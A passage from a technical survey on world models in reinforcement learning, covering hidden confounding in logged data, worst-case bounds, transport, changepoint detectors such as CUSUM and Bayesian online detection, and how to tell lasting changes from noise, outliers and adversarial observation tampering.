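Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from confounding in logged data, since self-delusion arises when a model acts on its predictions, even if it learned them correctly. Self-delusion disappears when the observations reveal the hidden situation, as they do in many tasks. The correction also requires knowing the causal graph, because if someone put the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice really would determine where the prize is.

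### Random actions and proxy variables

The most direct remedy for the cart is to let the agent choose some pushes at random. Random choices don't depend on the hills, so the average results of these pushes estimate the effects that the planner needs. With 25 random pushes of each size, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.32, which is small enough to distinguish the true difference of +1 from the log's −1. Even a million of the driver's pushes would not be enough to make that distinction.

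Random actions can be dangerous, for example when the actions are medical treatments. They can also be inefficient. Rezende and colleagues note that a policy that ignores its situation needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment. The results also apply only to current conditions, so if hills later appear at 90% of steps, the agent must repeat the experiment.

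If experiments are impossible, a proxy may help, which is a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden one. For the driver who makes mistakes 10% of the time, suppose a camera reports "slope" on 80% of hilly steps and 20% of flat ones. After pushes of 2, the cart moved 0.05 units on average when the camera reported a slope and 0.62 when it did not. We can calculate from the camera's error rates that hills made up 97% of the first group and 69% of the second. This gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is a movement of 0 on hills and 2 on flat ground. If the camera reported slopes equally often on hills and flat ground, the two equations would be the same and we couldn't solve them.

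*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies this idea when the proxies' error rates are unknown. It uses the previous and current observations as two proxies for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty, that influenced both a doctor's treatments and the results. The proxies work only if the context carries over from one step to the next, because otherwise earlier observations would contain no information about the current context.

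The method was tested on a simulated intensive-care patient with four health states, three treatments and a hidden risk profile, either low or high. The resulting policy received about 1.4% more reward than one based on a model that ignored the confounding. The method's predictions two or more steps ahead were also closer to the true distribution of health states.

This evidence is weak for two reasons. First, the proof requires certain matrices to be invertible, and therefore square. One of them relates the observed states to the combinations of state and context, but the simulation has four observed states and eight combinations, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the simulation. Second, the method corrects only the predicted rewards. The transition model still averages over the context in the proportions that the doctor's choices produced. With the driver's log, the transition model would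 still predict a movement of 0 after a push of 2.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounding methods make weaker assumptions and give a range instead of a single answer. Half of the driver's pushes were pushes of 2, and they moved the cart 0 units on average. The log contains nothing about what a push of 2 would have done on the other half of the steps. Suppose engineers know that the mean movement always lies between −3 and 3. Filling the gap with each extreme gives

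do(2): 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3 to 3) = −1.5 to 1.5

do(1): 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3 to 3) = −1 to 2.

Both ranges contain the true effects, 1 and 0. They also overlap, so they correctly leave open which push moves the cart further. A planner that picks the action with the best worst case would still choose the push of 1, because its lower limit is higher. The bounds guarantee that this push moves the cart by at least −1 on average, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that it is the best push.

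A change that doesn't show up in the logged means can still show up in the ranges. When hills cover 90% of steps, the driver pushes with 2 on 90% of steps, and the range for do(2) shrinks to between −0.3 and 0.3, which excludes the old effect of 1. An agent that had measured that effect by experiment could therefore tell from the driver's new log alone that something had changed.

Data from a second driver with different habits can narrow the ranges. If this driver pushes with 1 on hills and 2 on flat ground, the log gives −0.5 to 2.5 for do(2) and −2 to 1 for do(1). Both drivers faced the same hills, so each true effect must lie within both drivers' ranges. This leaves −0.5 to 1.5 for do(2) and −1 to 1 for do(1), and the cautious planner now chooses correctly. Li and colleagues combine datasets in this way, using the tightest upper bound from any of them.

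Several recent methods extend such bounds from single steps to long sequences of actions. *Counterfactual Rollouts* uses the worst case to compute a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the worst case into DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to learn the value of each action. Their version, Causal-DQN, makes the usual update to the value of the action the demonstrator took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and a move to the worst next state in a random sample.

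Causal-DQN was tested on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner trained on the demonstrator's games with part of the screen masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better to the learner than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the games. Ordinary DQN scored 0.10 when trained on the same data and 0.13 when it learned by playing the masked games itself.

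The gap is large, but three features of the experiment favoured Causal-DQN. Training stopped after a million steps, but the researchers report that a DQN playing for itself usually began to improve after three million. They also chose the masks to cover things the demonstrator looked at, and in Pong at least, a player can win without seeing them. Causal-DQN also gives higher values to actions the demonstrator took often, and this demonstrator was skilled. The comparison doesn't include an agent that only imitates the demonstrator, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling the confounding.

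Upper bounds are useful when the agent can still experiment. The bandit methods in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* use bounds computed from the log to help the agent learn faster from its own actions. Li and colleagues use upper bounds on each state's value for reward shaping, which gives the agent a small extra reward for moving to promising states. A loose bound can slow learning, but the form of shaping they use keeps the optimal policy the same.

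*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapts this to robots with continuous movements. In one test, a simulated hopping robot can't sense the angle of its thigh joint, one of 11 measurements available to the agent that produced the log. Without shaping, a standard learner reached less than half the performance of one with all the measurements. Across the simulated tasks, shaping with the upper bounds worked better than either no shaping or shaping that ignored the confounding. The exact bound is impractical to compute for continuous actions, so the method replaces the maximum over actions with an average over logged actions and considers only nearby next states. Because of these approximations, the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained network's values are upper bounds.

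### Transport to a new population

Suppose the agent learned about the cart at a site where half the steps are on hills, and must now work at one where 90% are. Causal researchers call this transport from a source to a target population. If the effects on hills and on flat ground are known separately, the new average for do(2) is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A structural break poses the same problem over time, with the old regime as the source and the new one as the target.

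The calculation assumes that only the share of hills differs between the sites. A selection diagram makes such assumptions explicit by adding a marker to every variable whose mechanism may differ. An effect measured at the source carries over if the outcome doesn't depend on the markers once we hold certain recorded variables fixed. For the cart, holding u fixed is enough, unless the motors may differ too.

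With u unrecorded, the agent can't separate the two effects. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) therefore combine several source datasets, each supplying part of the missing information. One useful variable is an instrument, which influences the action but affects the outcome only through that action. For example, a dispatcher might tell the driver to hurry at randomly chosen times. The method can also use proxies and negative controls. A negative control is a variable that the action can't affect or that can't affect the outcome. If it is still correlated with that action or outcome, a hidden influence is the likely reason.

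For single decisions and simple linear models, Liao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. For sequences of decisions, they assume Gaussian noise and linear approximations. All these results depend on a correct diagram, so after an unexpected break the agent would first have to find out which mechanisms had changed.

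### Causal Compose and agents made of modules

Many language-model agents work through separate modules, such as one for payments and another for shipping. Song and Cai (2027) study how confounding affects such agents in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper due for presentation in May 2027. Their first theorem concerns a model that has learned the logged data perfectly. When the agent intervenes, the model's mean squared error is at least the squared distance between its prediction and the true interventional average. For the cart, this squared distance is 1. After the handover, the model trained on the driver's log had an error of 2.25, which is 1 more than the 1.25 that a correct model without u would have.

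The second theorem describes how the error spreads. In a linear system, we multiply the effects along each causal path from one module to another, then add the products. If each unit of cart movement shifts a loading arm by 3 units, an average error of 1 in the cart becomes 3 in the arm, and the extra squared error becomes 9. A second path from the cart to the arm with an effect of −3 would cancel the arm's error.

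In simulations, stronger confounding increased the squared error of a sequence model from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.040. The evidence that errors grow with the depth of the graph is much weaker. The gap between the two models was 3.39 at depth 1, 3.31 at depth 6 and 4.24 at depth 8. Across six depths, the rank correlation between depth and gap was only 0.54.

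Song and Cai's system, Causal Compose, looks for connections between modules by checking whether an action in one is followed by a change in another. It then links the modules' models along these connections and can block actions whose prerequisites are missing. It treats the agent's actions as interventions, which is safe only if no hidden variable influenced the agent's choices. It would also treat the driver's pushes as interventions.

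The system keeps a connection after a single match. If E is the number of true connections, q the probability that the relevant intervention takes place on a trial and r the probability of detecting its effect, then

N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (q·r)

trials per connection are enough to find all of them with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 10 connections, a 5% chance of failure, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives ln(200)/0.1, or about 53 trials. If the intervention takes place only 2% of the time, the number rises to 530.

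The theorem doesn't rule out false connections, and because the system keeps an edge after a single match, more data makes them more likely. If two unrelated modules appear to match by coincidence on 2% of trials, the probability that the system has connected them is about 66% after 53 trials and almost 100% after 530. The system also checks the direction and timing of responses, which should make coincidences rarer, but the proof doesn't cover how well this works. Song and Cai's guarantee that the causal model predicts better doesn't account for false connections either. It also requires the errors in the modules' own models to be small compared with the confounding, so an ordinary sequence model may do better when confounding is weak.

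Song and Cai also tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and on the retail and airline customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The percentages of completed tasks were:

| Method | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

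Causal Compose came first on all three. But ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, so a difference between two methods has a standard error of about 6 percentage points if their runs are independent. Its lead of 7.8 points over an agent with no world model could easily be due to chance. Song and Cai advise reading most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

Agents given the true causal graph did worse than Causal Compose on every set of tasks, so the graph's accuracy can't explain the whole gain. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. None of these tests varied the amount of hidden confounding, so the improvements may come more from clearer instructions and blocked mistakes than from better predictions of the effects of interventions.

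## Detecting a structural break from prediction errors

A world model makes a prediction at every step, which the agent can compare with what happened. When the rules of an environment are deterministic, a single wrong prediction reveals a change. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes an agent that stores the rules of Monopoly as a graph and detects a new property price as soon as it contradicts the graph. But if someone swaps a die for one with more sides, most rolls still look ordinary, and the agent has to track them until it is confident that their distribution has shifted. Most world models face this harder problem, because noise produces some large errors even when nothing has changed.

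### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the cart is on flat ground and its model correctly predicts d = a until the gain b falls from 1 to 0.5. Let z be the error (predicted minus actual movement) divided by the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent uses pushes of 1, the average z rises from 0 to 1 after the break. An alarm that sounds whenever a single z exceeds 3 would take about 44 pushes on average to detect this break, and would give a false alarm about every 740 pushes when there is no break.

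The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does better by adding up small errors that persist. E. S. Page published it in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a plain sum of errors would wander further from zero over time even without a break. Subtracting the slack k at every step pulls the sum down, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero, so a long period without a break can't offset later evidence of one.

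With k = 0.5 and h = 8, pushes of 1 raise S_t by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step after the break, so S_t reaches 8 after 16 pushes and passes the alarm level after 17. Pushes of 2 shift the error by two standard deviations, so S_t rises by 1.5 per step and passes the alarm level after 6 pushes. These figures ignore noise. Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas gives, accounts for it and yields average delays of about 16 and 6 pushes, with a false alarm about every 19,000 pushes.

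A higher h makes both false alarms and detections slower, but not equally. The first three rows below come from tables that SAS Institute (1999) published in *XCHART Statement*, and the last from Siegmund's formula, all for k = 0.5:

| h | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |
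| 8 | about 19,000 | about 16 |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds only 2 steps to the delay.

The slack k determines which shifts the test can find quickly. The best choice is half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. If b falls only to 0.95, pushes of 1 shift the error by 0.1 standard deviations. This is less than k, so S_t has no upward trend, and the alarm takes about 4,800 pushes. With a smaller k, the test would find this change sooner but would react more slowly to large ones.

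The test as written only detects errors that become more positive. A motor that suddenly gets stronger makes the errors negative, so engineers usually run a second sum to detect negative shifts, which doubles the rate of false alarms. Backward pushes also reverse the sign of the error. Multiplying each error by the direction of the push corrects this.

After an alarm, the agent can also estimate when the break happened by taking the step after S_t was last zero. It can use this estimate to decide which transitions are stale.

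All of these figures assume that errors are independent from step to step. In an example from Bourazas, the average time to a false alarm drops from 200 steps to 38 when each error carries over half of the previous one. The cart without a hill sensor also makes dependent errors. Its model predicts a − 1, so on a hill it overestimates the movement by 1 unit, or 0.89 standard deviations of its usual error. S_t then rises by about 0.39 per step, and any hill longer than about 20 steps sets off an alarm even though no mechanism has changed. The usual remedy is to predict each error from earlier ones and run the test on what remains.

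### How fast a detector can be

How quickly any detector can work depends on how different the old and new dynamics are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we take the probability of each observation under the new dynamics, divide by its probability under the old ones, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the observations that the new dynamics produce. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical result that when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible average delay is about

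delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the rate of false alarms per step and D is the KL divergence. CUSUM reaches this limit if its increments are the logarithms of these probability ratios. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence: each observation after the break supplies D units on average, and the alarm has to wait for ln(1/α) units.

When the cart's gain halves, D = a²/2, which is 0.5 for a push of 1 and 2 for a push of 2. With one false alarm every 19,000 steps, the formula gives delays of about 20 and 5 pushes. The test above took 16 and 6, so the approximation is rough at this false-alarm rate. By the same formula, making false alarms a thousand times rarer raises the delay for pushes of 1 only from 20 to about 34, while doubling the size of the pushes cuts it to a quarter. An agent can therefore detect the change much sooner by choosing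 larger pushes.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM needs a target shift in advance and gives only a yes-or-no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last changepoint. Their algorithm needs a hazard H, the probability of a break at any given step. If regimes last λ steps on average and a break is always equally likely, H = 1/λ. After each observation, the algorithm does the following:

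1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the observation is, given only the earlier data from that run.
2. It multiplies this by the run length's previous weight and by 1 − H, which gives the weight of a run that is now one step longer.
3. It repeats the multiplication with H in place of 1 − H and adds up the results, which gives the weight of a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, then updates the estimates belonging to each run.

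Suppose λ is 1,000, the cart's old gain is firmly established as 1, and the prior for a new gain is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the errors after the break are exactly average, a break at the true changepoint becomes more probable than no break after 19 pushes of 1 or 5 pushes of 2. These delays are close to those of CUSUM, even though the algorithm isn't given the size of the shift. If λ is 100, detection with pushes of 1 takes only 14 steps, but ordinary noise is also more likely to cause a false detection.

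The run lengths also determine how much past data the next prediction uses. If a run length of 19 is most probable, the prediction relies mainly on the last 19 transitions. The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, and so does the computation per step. Adams and MacKay limit this growth by dropping run lengths with negligible probability, which makes the average computation per step roughly proportional to the length of a typical regime.

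They demonstrated the algorithm on measurements from a drilled well, daily stock returns and dates of coal-mine explosions. In the well data, the inferred breaks lined up with visible jumps. But no agent chose actions in any of these datasets, and the results are plots without counts of false alarms. The algorithm also assumes that each regime's parameters are independent of earlier ones, so when ice returns to the cart's floor, the algorithm has to estimate the gain of 0.5 again without using its earlier estimate.

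### MBCD: testing against a bank of models

A system that keeps its old models can recognise when an earlier regime returns. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) does this with MBCD, a method that stores one model per regime. Each model consists of five neural networks that together predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward.

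MBCD runs a CUSUM test for every stored model. At each step, it divides the probability of the latest transition under that model by its probability under the current one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the model's sum. Because the test compares whole predicted distributions, it combines evidence from all the measurements. When a sum passes the threshold h, MBCD switches to the corresponding model.

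Comparing two models can detect a break much faster than adding up raw errors. For example, when the planner pushes by the full remaining distance and the gain has halved, the pushes shrink from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Ignoring noise, the simple test's S_t rises to 7.4 and then falls, because the later pushes are so small that their errors are below k, so it never reaches 8. If the bank contains a model with a gain of 0.5, the first push alone adds 12.5 to that model's sum. Later pushes add less and less, but on average they don't reduce the sum.

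When a regime occurs for the first time, no stored model fits it. MBCD therefore keeps an extra sum for a hypothetical model whose predictions are always wrong by δ standard deviations, with δ set to 2 or 2.5. This sum rises when the current model's squared errors, divided by its predicted variance, average more than δ².

This requirement is strict for the cart, because with δ = 2 the average squared error must exceed 4. If the gain halves, pushes of 1 give an average of only 2 (1 from noise and 1 from the shift), so the sum has no upward trend. Pushes of 2 give an average of 5, which raises the sum by about 0.5 per push. With h = 100, the alarm would take about 200 pushes.

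Alegre and colleagues used h = 100 for a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah and h = 1,000 for a particle in a maze. For known models, h = 100 guarantees a false-alarm rate below about 10⁻⁴³ per step. Such a high threshold is practical for the robot because each step supplies 17 measurements and a reward, so evidence builds up much faster than on the cart. But MBCD has to learn its models, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. In each new regime, MBCD delays testing for a warm-up period that lasts until the five networks agree well enough.

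In the robot experiments, the researchers added a headwind, changed the target speed, disabled joints or reversed the direction of a joint's torque. They report that the sums passed the threshold within a few steps of a change, and that MBCD reused its stored models when similar conditions returned. In another test, with conditions changing every 25 steps, MBCD earned nearly as much reward as an agent that knew about every change immediately. However, it never gave the headwind its own model. The researchers explain that the wind barely changed the robot's movements, and MBCD lost little reward by ignoring it. Their evidence on detection is mainly plots from a few kinds of change, without a false-alarm rate or an average delay to compare with other methods.

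### A novelty bound for Dreamer

A threshold such as h requires some idea of how large the errors will be after a break. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid this for DreamerV2, a world model that combines the current image with a memory of earlier steps. Their method compares DreamerV2's full estimate of the current situation with three poorer estimates. One uses only the memory, one uses only the image, and one uses neither. The KL divergence measures how far each is from the full estimate. The alarm sounds when

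memory-only divergence > no-information divergence − image-only divergence.

Suppose that in a familiar environment the memory-only estimate is off by 1, the image-only estimate by 4 and the no-information estimate by 20. The memory-only error is less than 20 − 4 = 16, so there is no alarm. If the dynamics change and the memory-only error rises to 18, it exceeds 16 and triggers the alarm. The model supplies both sides of the comparison, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

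Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simple gridworlds, four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, then changed the environments without retraining the agents. They compared the bound with RIQN, an older method that feeds the errors of several recurrent networks into CUSUM tests. The table shows some of their results. AUC is the probability that a score from after the change is higher than one from before it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

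| Change | Bound: delay in steps | Bound: AUC | RIQN: delay in steps | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: actions swapped | ≤ 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| Freeway: cars invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest: gravity added | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
| Boxing: one arm | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| Walker: high friction | 5.9 | ≥ 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole: high damping | 25.0 | 0.77 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
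| Quadruped: high damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

The bound worked best when the change was obvious in the next image. Changes in physical properties were harder to detect, and neither method detected changes in the quadruped's damping much better than chance. One likely reason is that the bound is applied to each step separately, so it can't add up small errors the way CUSUM does.

The bound raised far fewer false alarms than RIQN. Its false-positive rate was at most 0.01 in every unchanged environment, while RIQN's averaged 0.31 on Atari and 0.28 on the robot tasks. RIQN's short delays on cart-pole are less impressive because its false-positive rate there was as high as 0.68. RIQN runs a separate test on every feature of the observation, and each test adds its own false alarms, so the high rate isn't necessarily a fault of CUSUM. *DARLING* (2026), which runs separate detectors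 for different combinations of state and action, limits the total false-alarm probability by adding up the probabilities for all its detectors. Even a rate of 0.01 may be too high for continuous use. If it is a rate per step, it allows one false alarm every 100 steps, compared with one every 19,000 for the cart's test.

The bound also depends on the kind of world model. On Freeway, a transformer-based model took about 3 to 13 steps to detect changes that DreamerV2 detected immediately. Diffusion models that generate images directly have no suitable internal estimates, so the researchers compared predicted images instead and set the threshold by hand.

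### Recent comparisons of detectors

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors, including CUSUM and an ensemble of dynamics models, on nine kinds of disturbance, using an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors reliably identified corrupted observations and switches between regimes. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect. The cart's halved gain is a change in the effects of actions, the kind of disturbance that matters most to a planner. These results come from one environment and one trained agent, so the detectors may rank differently elsewhere.

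*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that a very simple detector can match or beat more complex ones. It uses only the average of an episode and a measure of how similar the episode is to the training data. On standard tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives and used roughly 600 times less computation. The paper concludes that many kinds of anomaly leave traces in simple statistics. This may hold for most of the anomalies in those tests, but replanning can remove such traces, as it does with the cart's halved gain. A detector that compares each movement with the push that caused it has much more information to use.

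*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors that monitor rewards in teams of agents. The fastest detector produced many repeated alarms, while one that almost never gave a false alarm often missed the change. Adjusting a detector's settings reduced one problem but worsened the other, as adjusting h does.

### Changes that escape detection

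A detector needs a baseline for normal errors, but a fixed baseline is unreliable while the model is still learning. A baseline set early in training, when errors are large, can miss a later break that only raises errors back to that level. Many detectors therefore use a moving baseline. For example, *Changepoint-Aware World Models* compares the model's loss with its recent average because ordinary learning would trigger a fixed threshold. The paper leaves gradual changes to future work.

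A moving baseline can hide a gradual change from the test. Suppose the cart's battery drains, so that the gain b falls by 0.001 per step for 500 steps, while the agent keeps using pushes of 1. The average error then rises by 0.002 standard deviations per step. If the baseline is the average of the previous 100 errors, it lags about 50 steps behind, so each new error is on average only about 0.1 standard deviations above it. This is less than k = 0.5, so S_t has no upward trend, and b can fall by half without an alarm. With a fixed baseline from before the drain, the alarm would go off after about 340 steps, when b is 0.66. An agent could run both tests, using the moving baseline to detect sudden breaks and the fixed one to detect slow drift.

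An abrupt break also has to trigger the alarm before the moving baseline adjusts to the larger errors. After 100 steps, the baseline contains only errors from the new regime, so new errors look normal.

Continued training can have the same effect, since the model may learn the new dynamics before the evidence is large enough. If retraining halves the cart's average error every 10 pushes, S_t reaches only about 2.5 with pushes of 1. Missing the break is less harmful if the model has already adapted, but the agent then has no signal that its replay buffer contains stale data or that its policy may be outdated. Testing the errors of a frozen copy of the old model avoids this problem.

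No choice of baseline helps if the agent's actions don't reveal the change. The KL divergence, a²/2, is close to zero once the cart rests at its target, so the shortest possible detection delay becomes extremely long. The same is true of the newly opened shortcut that the planner never tries. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls this an information-theoretic failure of passive detection, because the data don't contain the evidence that even a better test would need.

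The detector can also raise false alarms in places the agent has rarely visited. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed a gridworld from left to right, then disabled the goal. The detector often responded to the view back through an open door, which the agent could have seen during training but rarely did. Its accuracy in identifying new transitions was only 49%, but rose to 91% after training from both sides of the map.

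An agent can get the missing evidence by acting to test its model. For example, the resting cart could make one push of 2 every 100 steps and return afterwards. If it compares its model with one that has a gain of 0.5, each test push supplies 2 units of evidence on average. Five pushes are enough to pass h = 8, so the agent would typically detect the halved gain within about 500 steps.

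## Telling a lasting change from noise and tampering

When an agent detects that its predictions have got worse, it has to work out why. Suppose the cart opens a door by pressing a button, and one day the door sensor still shows a closed door after the press. The button may have failed by chance, as it sometimes does, in which case the cart should press it again. The power may be out for an hour, in which case it should wait. Someone may have tampered with the sensor so that it shows a closed door when the door is open, and the cart then needs another way to check the door. Or the building's owner may have assigned the door to another button. That is a structural break, and the cart has to learn the new rule.

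### How many failures are enough

Suppose a press fails 10% of the time if nothing has changed and 95% of the time if the rule has changed, and the prior chance of a change is 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The odds start at 1 to 999, so after three failures in a row they are 9.5³/999, or about 0.86 to 1.

| Failures in a row | Probability that the rule has changed |
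|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 99% |

After three failures in a row, the agent should still be undecided about whether the rule has changed. Such a run happens only once in 1,000 tries under the old rule, but changes are just as rare. A success is stronger evidence against a change than a failure is for one, because it multiplies the odds of a change by 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. If the fifth press opens the door after four failures, the probability of a change drops from 89% to 31%.

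The result also depends on the prior, which an agent rarely knows. If the prior probability of a change is 1 in 100, three failures raise it to 90%, but if it is 1 in 10,000, they raise it to only 8%. However, an agent whose prior is too low by a factor of 9.5 needs only one more failure to make up for it.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying by 9.5 each time assumes that, under a given rule, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. A power cut breaks this assumption. Suppose the power is off 5% of the time, for an hour at a stretch, and the button fails on about 5.3% of presses when the power is on. The overall failure rate is still 10%, but the chance of five quick failures in a row under the old rule is now about 5%, because a single power cut can cause all five. If failures were independent, it would be 1 in 100,000.

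Five quick failures then give a probability of only about 1.5% that the rule has changed, instead of 99%. Pressing the button more often in the same hour doesn't help, since every press would fail during a power cut. The agent has to space its presses more than an hour apart, so that no power cut covers two of them. To notice the problem, it needs records of whether past failures came in clusters, because the average failure rate is 10% with or without power cuts.

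An opponent who can block the door is also a shared cause of the failures. If the agent gives such an opponent a prior probability of 1%, five failures raise the probability of a new rule to only about 7%. Spacing out the presses doesn't solve this, because the opponent can block the door every time, however long the agent waits.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

A single faulty reading can set off a false alarm in the standard changepoint tests described earlier. In the cart's CUSUM test, with k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 8, a reading that is wrong by 10 standard deviations adds 9.5 to the sum, which is enough to trigger the alarm. One remedy is to clip each error before adding it to the sum. *Robust change point tests by bounded transformations* (2019) generalizes this by applying cumulative-sum tests to observations after a transformation with a fixed maximum. A test that Page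 published in 1955 used only the signs of the observations, so an error of 10 counted no more than an error of 1.

If the cart's test clips errors at 2 standard deviations, no single reading can add more than 1.5 to the sum, so an alarm takes at least six readings. Clipping also delays the detection of real breaks. Based on the average increase per step, the test detects a halved gain after 20 pushes of 1 instead of 17, or after 8 pushes of 2 instead of 6. The delay grows most for large breaks. A change that shifts every error by 10 standard deviations takes six steps to detect instead of one. Clipping also makes false alarms rarer, so engineers can recover some of this time by lowering the alarm level.

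Discarding extreme errors altogether can hide the worst breaks. If someone swaps the motor's wires, a push of 5 produces an error of 10 units, or 20 standard deviations. A test that discards every error above 3 standard deviations would ignore that push and every similar one after it.

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, divide the data into segments, each with its own typical value. Their method chooses the division that minimizes the sum of the errors within segments plus a penalty β for each changepoint. With ordinary squared errors, one extreme reading adds so much to this sum that the method puts it in a segment of its own. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that this can happen with any error measure that has no upper limit, so they recommend capping the squared error at a constant K².

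The cap sets a minimum length for segments. A run of n readings can add at most n·K² to the loss, so giving it a separate segment can lower the penalised loss only if n is greater than β/K². For example, with K² = 9 and β = 45, every segment must have at least six readings. The method then ignores a glitch of one or two readings, but it also treats a real regime of four readings as outliers, and it can't identify any new regime before the sixth reading.

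The method separates brief disturbances from lasting ones, whatever their cause, so it can't tell a lasting sensor fault from a lasting change in the world. A sensor that sticks at one value for 20 steps, for example, would look like a new regime. Separating disturbances by duration is enough for some applications. Fearnhead and Rigaill report that the method reliably distinguished tampering with wireless security devices from short-term environmental effects.

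Adams and MacKay's Bayesian detector found sensible breaks in measurements from a drilled well, but they used a version of the data without the outliers. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, left the outliers in, and the standard detector mistook some of them for changepoints. Their version gives extreme observations less weight when it estimates each regime's parameters. They prove that, for a broad class of models, an observation, however extreme, has only a limited effect on these estimates.

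Altamirano and colleagues also compared the two detectors on artificial data with 600 observations, six changepoints and 2% outliers. On average over ten runs, 91% of the changepoints reported by the robust detector were real, compared with 60% for the standard one. The robust detector also found 88% of the real changepoints, compared with 83%. Its average delay was 1.6 steps, compared with 1.1 for the standard detector. They conclude that robustness caused no delay, but ten runs with such variable delays can't rule out a small one. They also used the full dataset to set the weights, which an agent working in real time couldn't do, although they found the results weren't very sensitive to this choice.

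In one example of tampering, from April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard detector wrongly flagged the drop as a lasting change, while the robust one did not.

### Adversarial noise

Robust methods work best against errors that are large and brief. An opponent can instead make small changes to every observation. Researchers formalise this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the opponent replaces the true observation o with an altered one, õ, subject to a limit ε:

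|õᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel or measurement i.

An opponent alters the agent's observations to reduce the agent's total reward. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation õ, but the environment responds according to its true state. The environment's dynamics never change, so an agent that relearned them from the altered observations would replace a correct model with a wrong one.

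Alterations within the same limit can do different amounts of harm. Suppose the cart measures its distance from the target with an error of at most 0.5 units. Random errors largely cancel out over many readings, but if an opponent adds 0.5 to every reading, the cart always stops 0.5 units past the target.

A world model with a memory can carry an error forward. Suppose an agent's estimate of its position combines 80% of its previous estimate with 20% of the latest reading. One reading that is wrong by 5 units shifts the estimate by 1 unit, and about a third of that shift remains five steps later, even if every later reading is correct. The learned memory in Dreamer agents is more complicated, but each latent state also depends on earlier ones, so an error in one state can affect later states and any rollout that starts from them.

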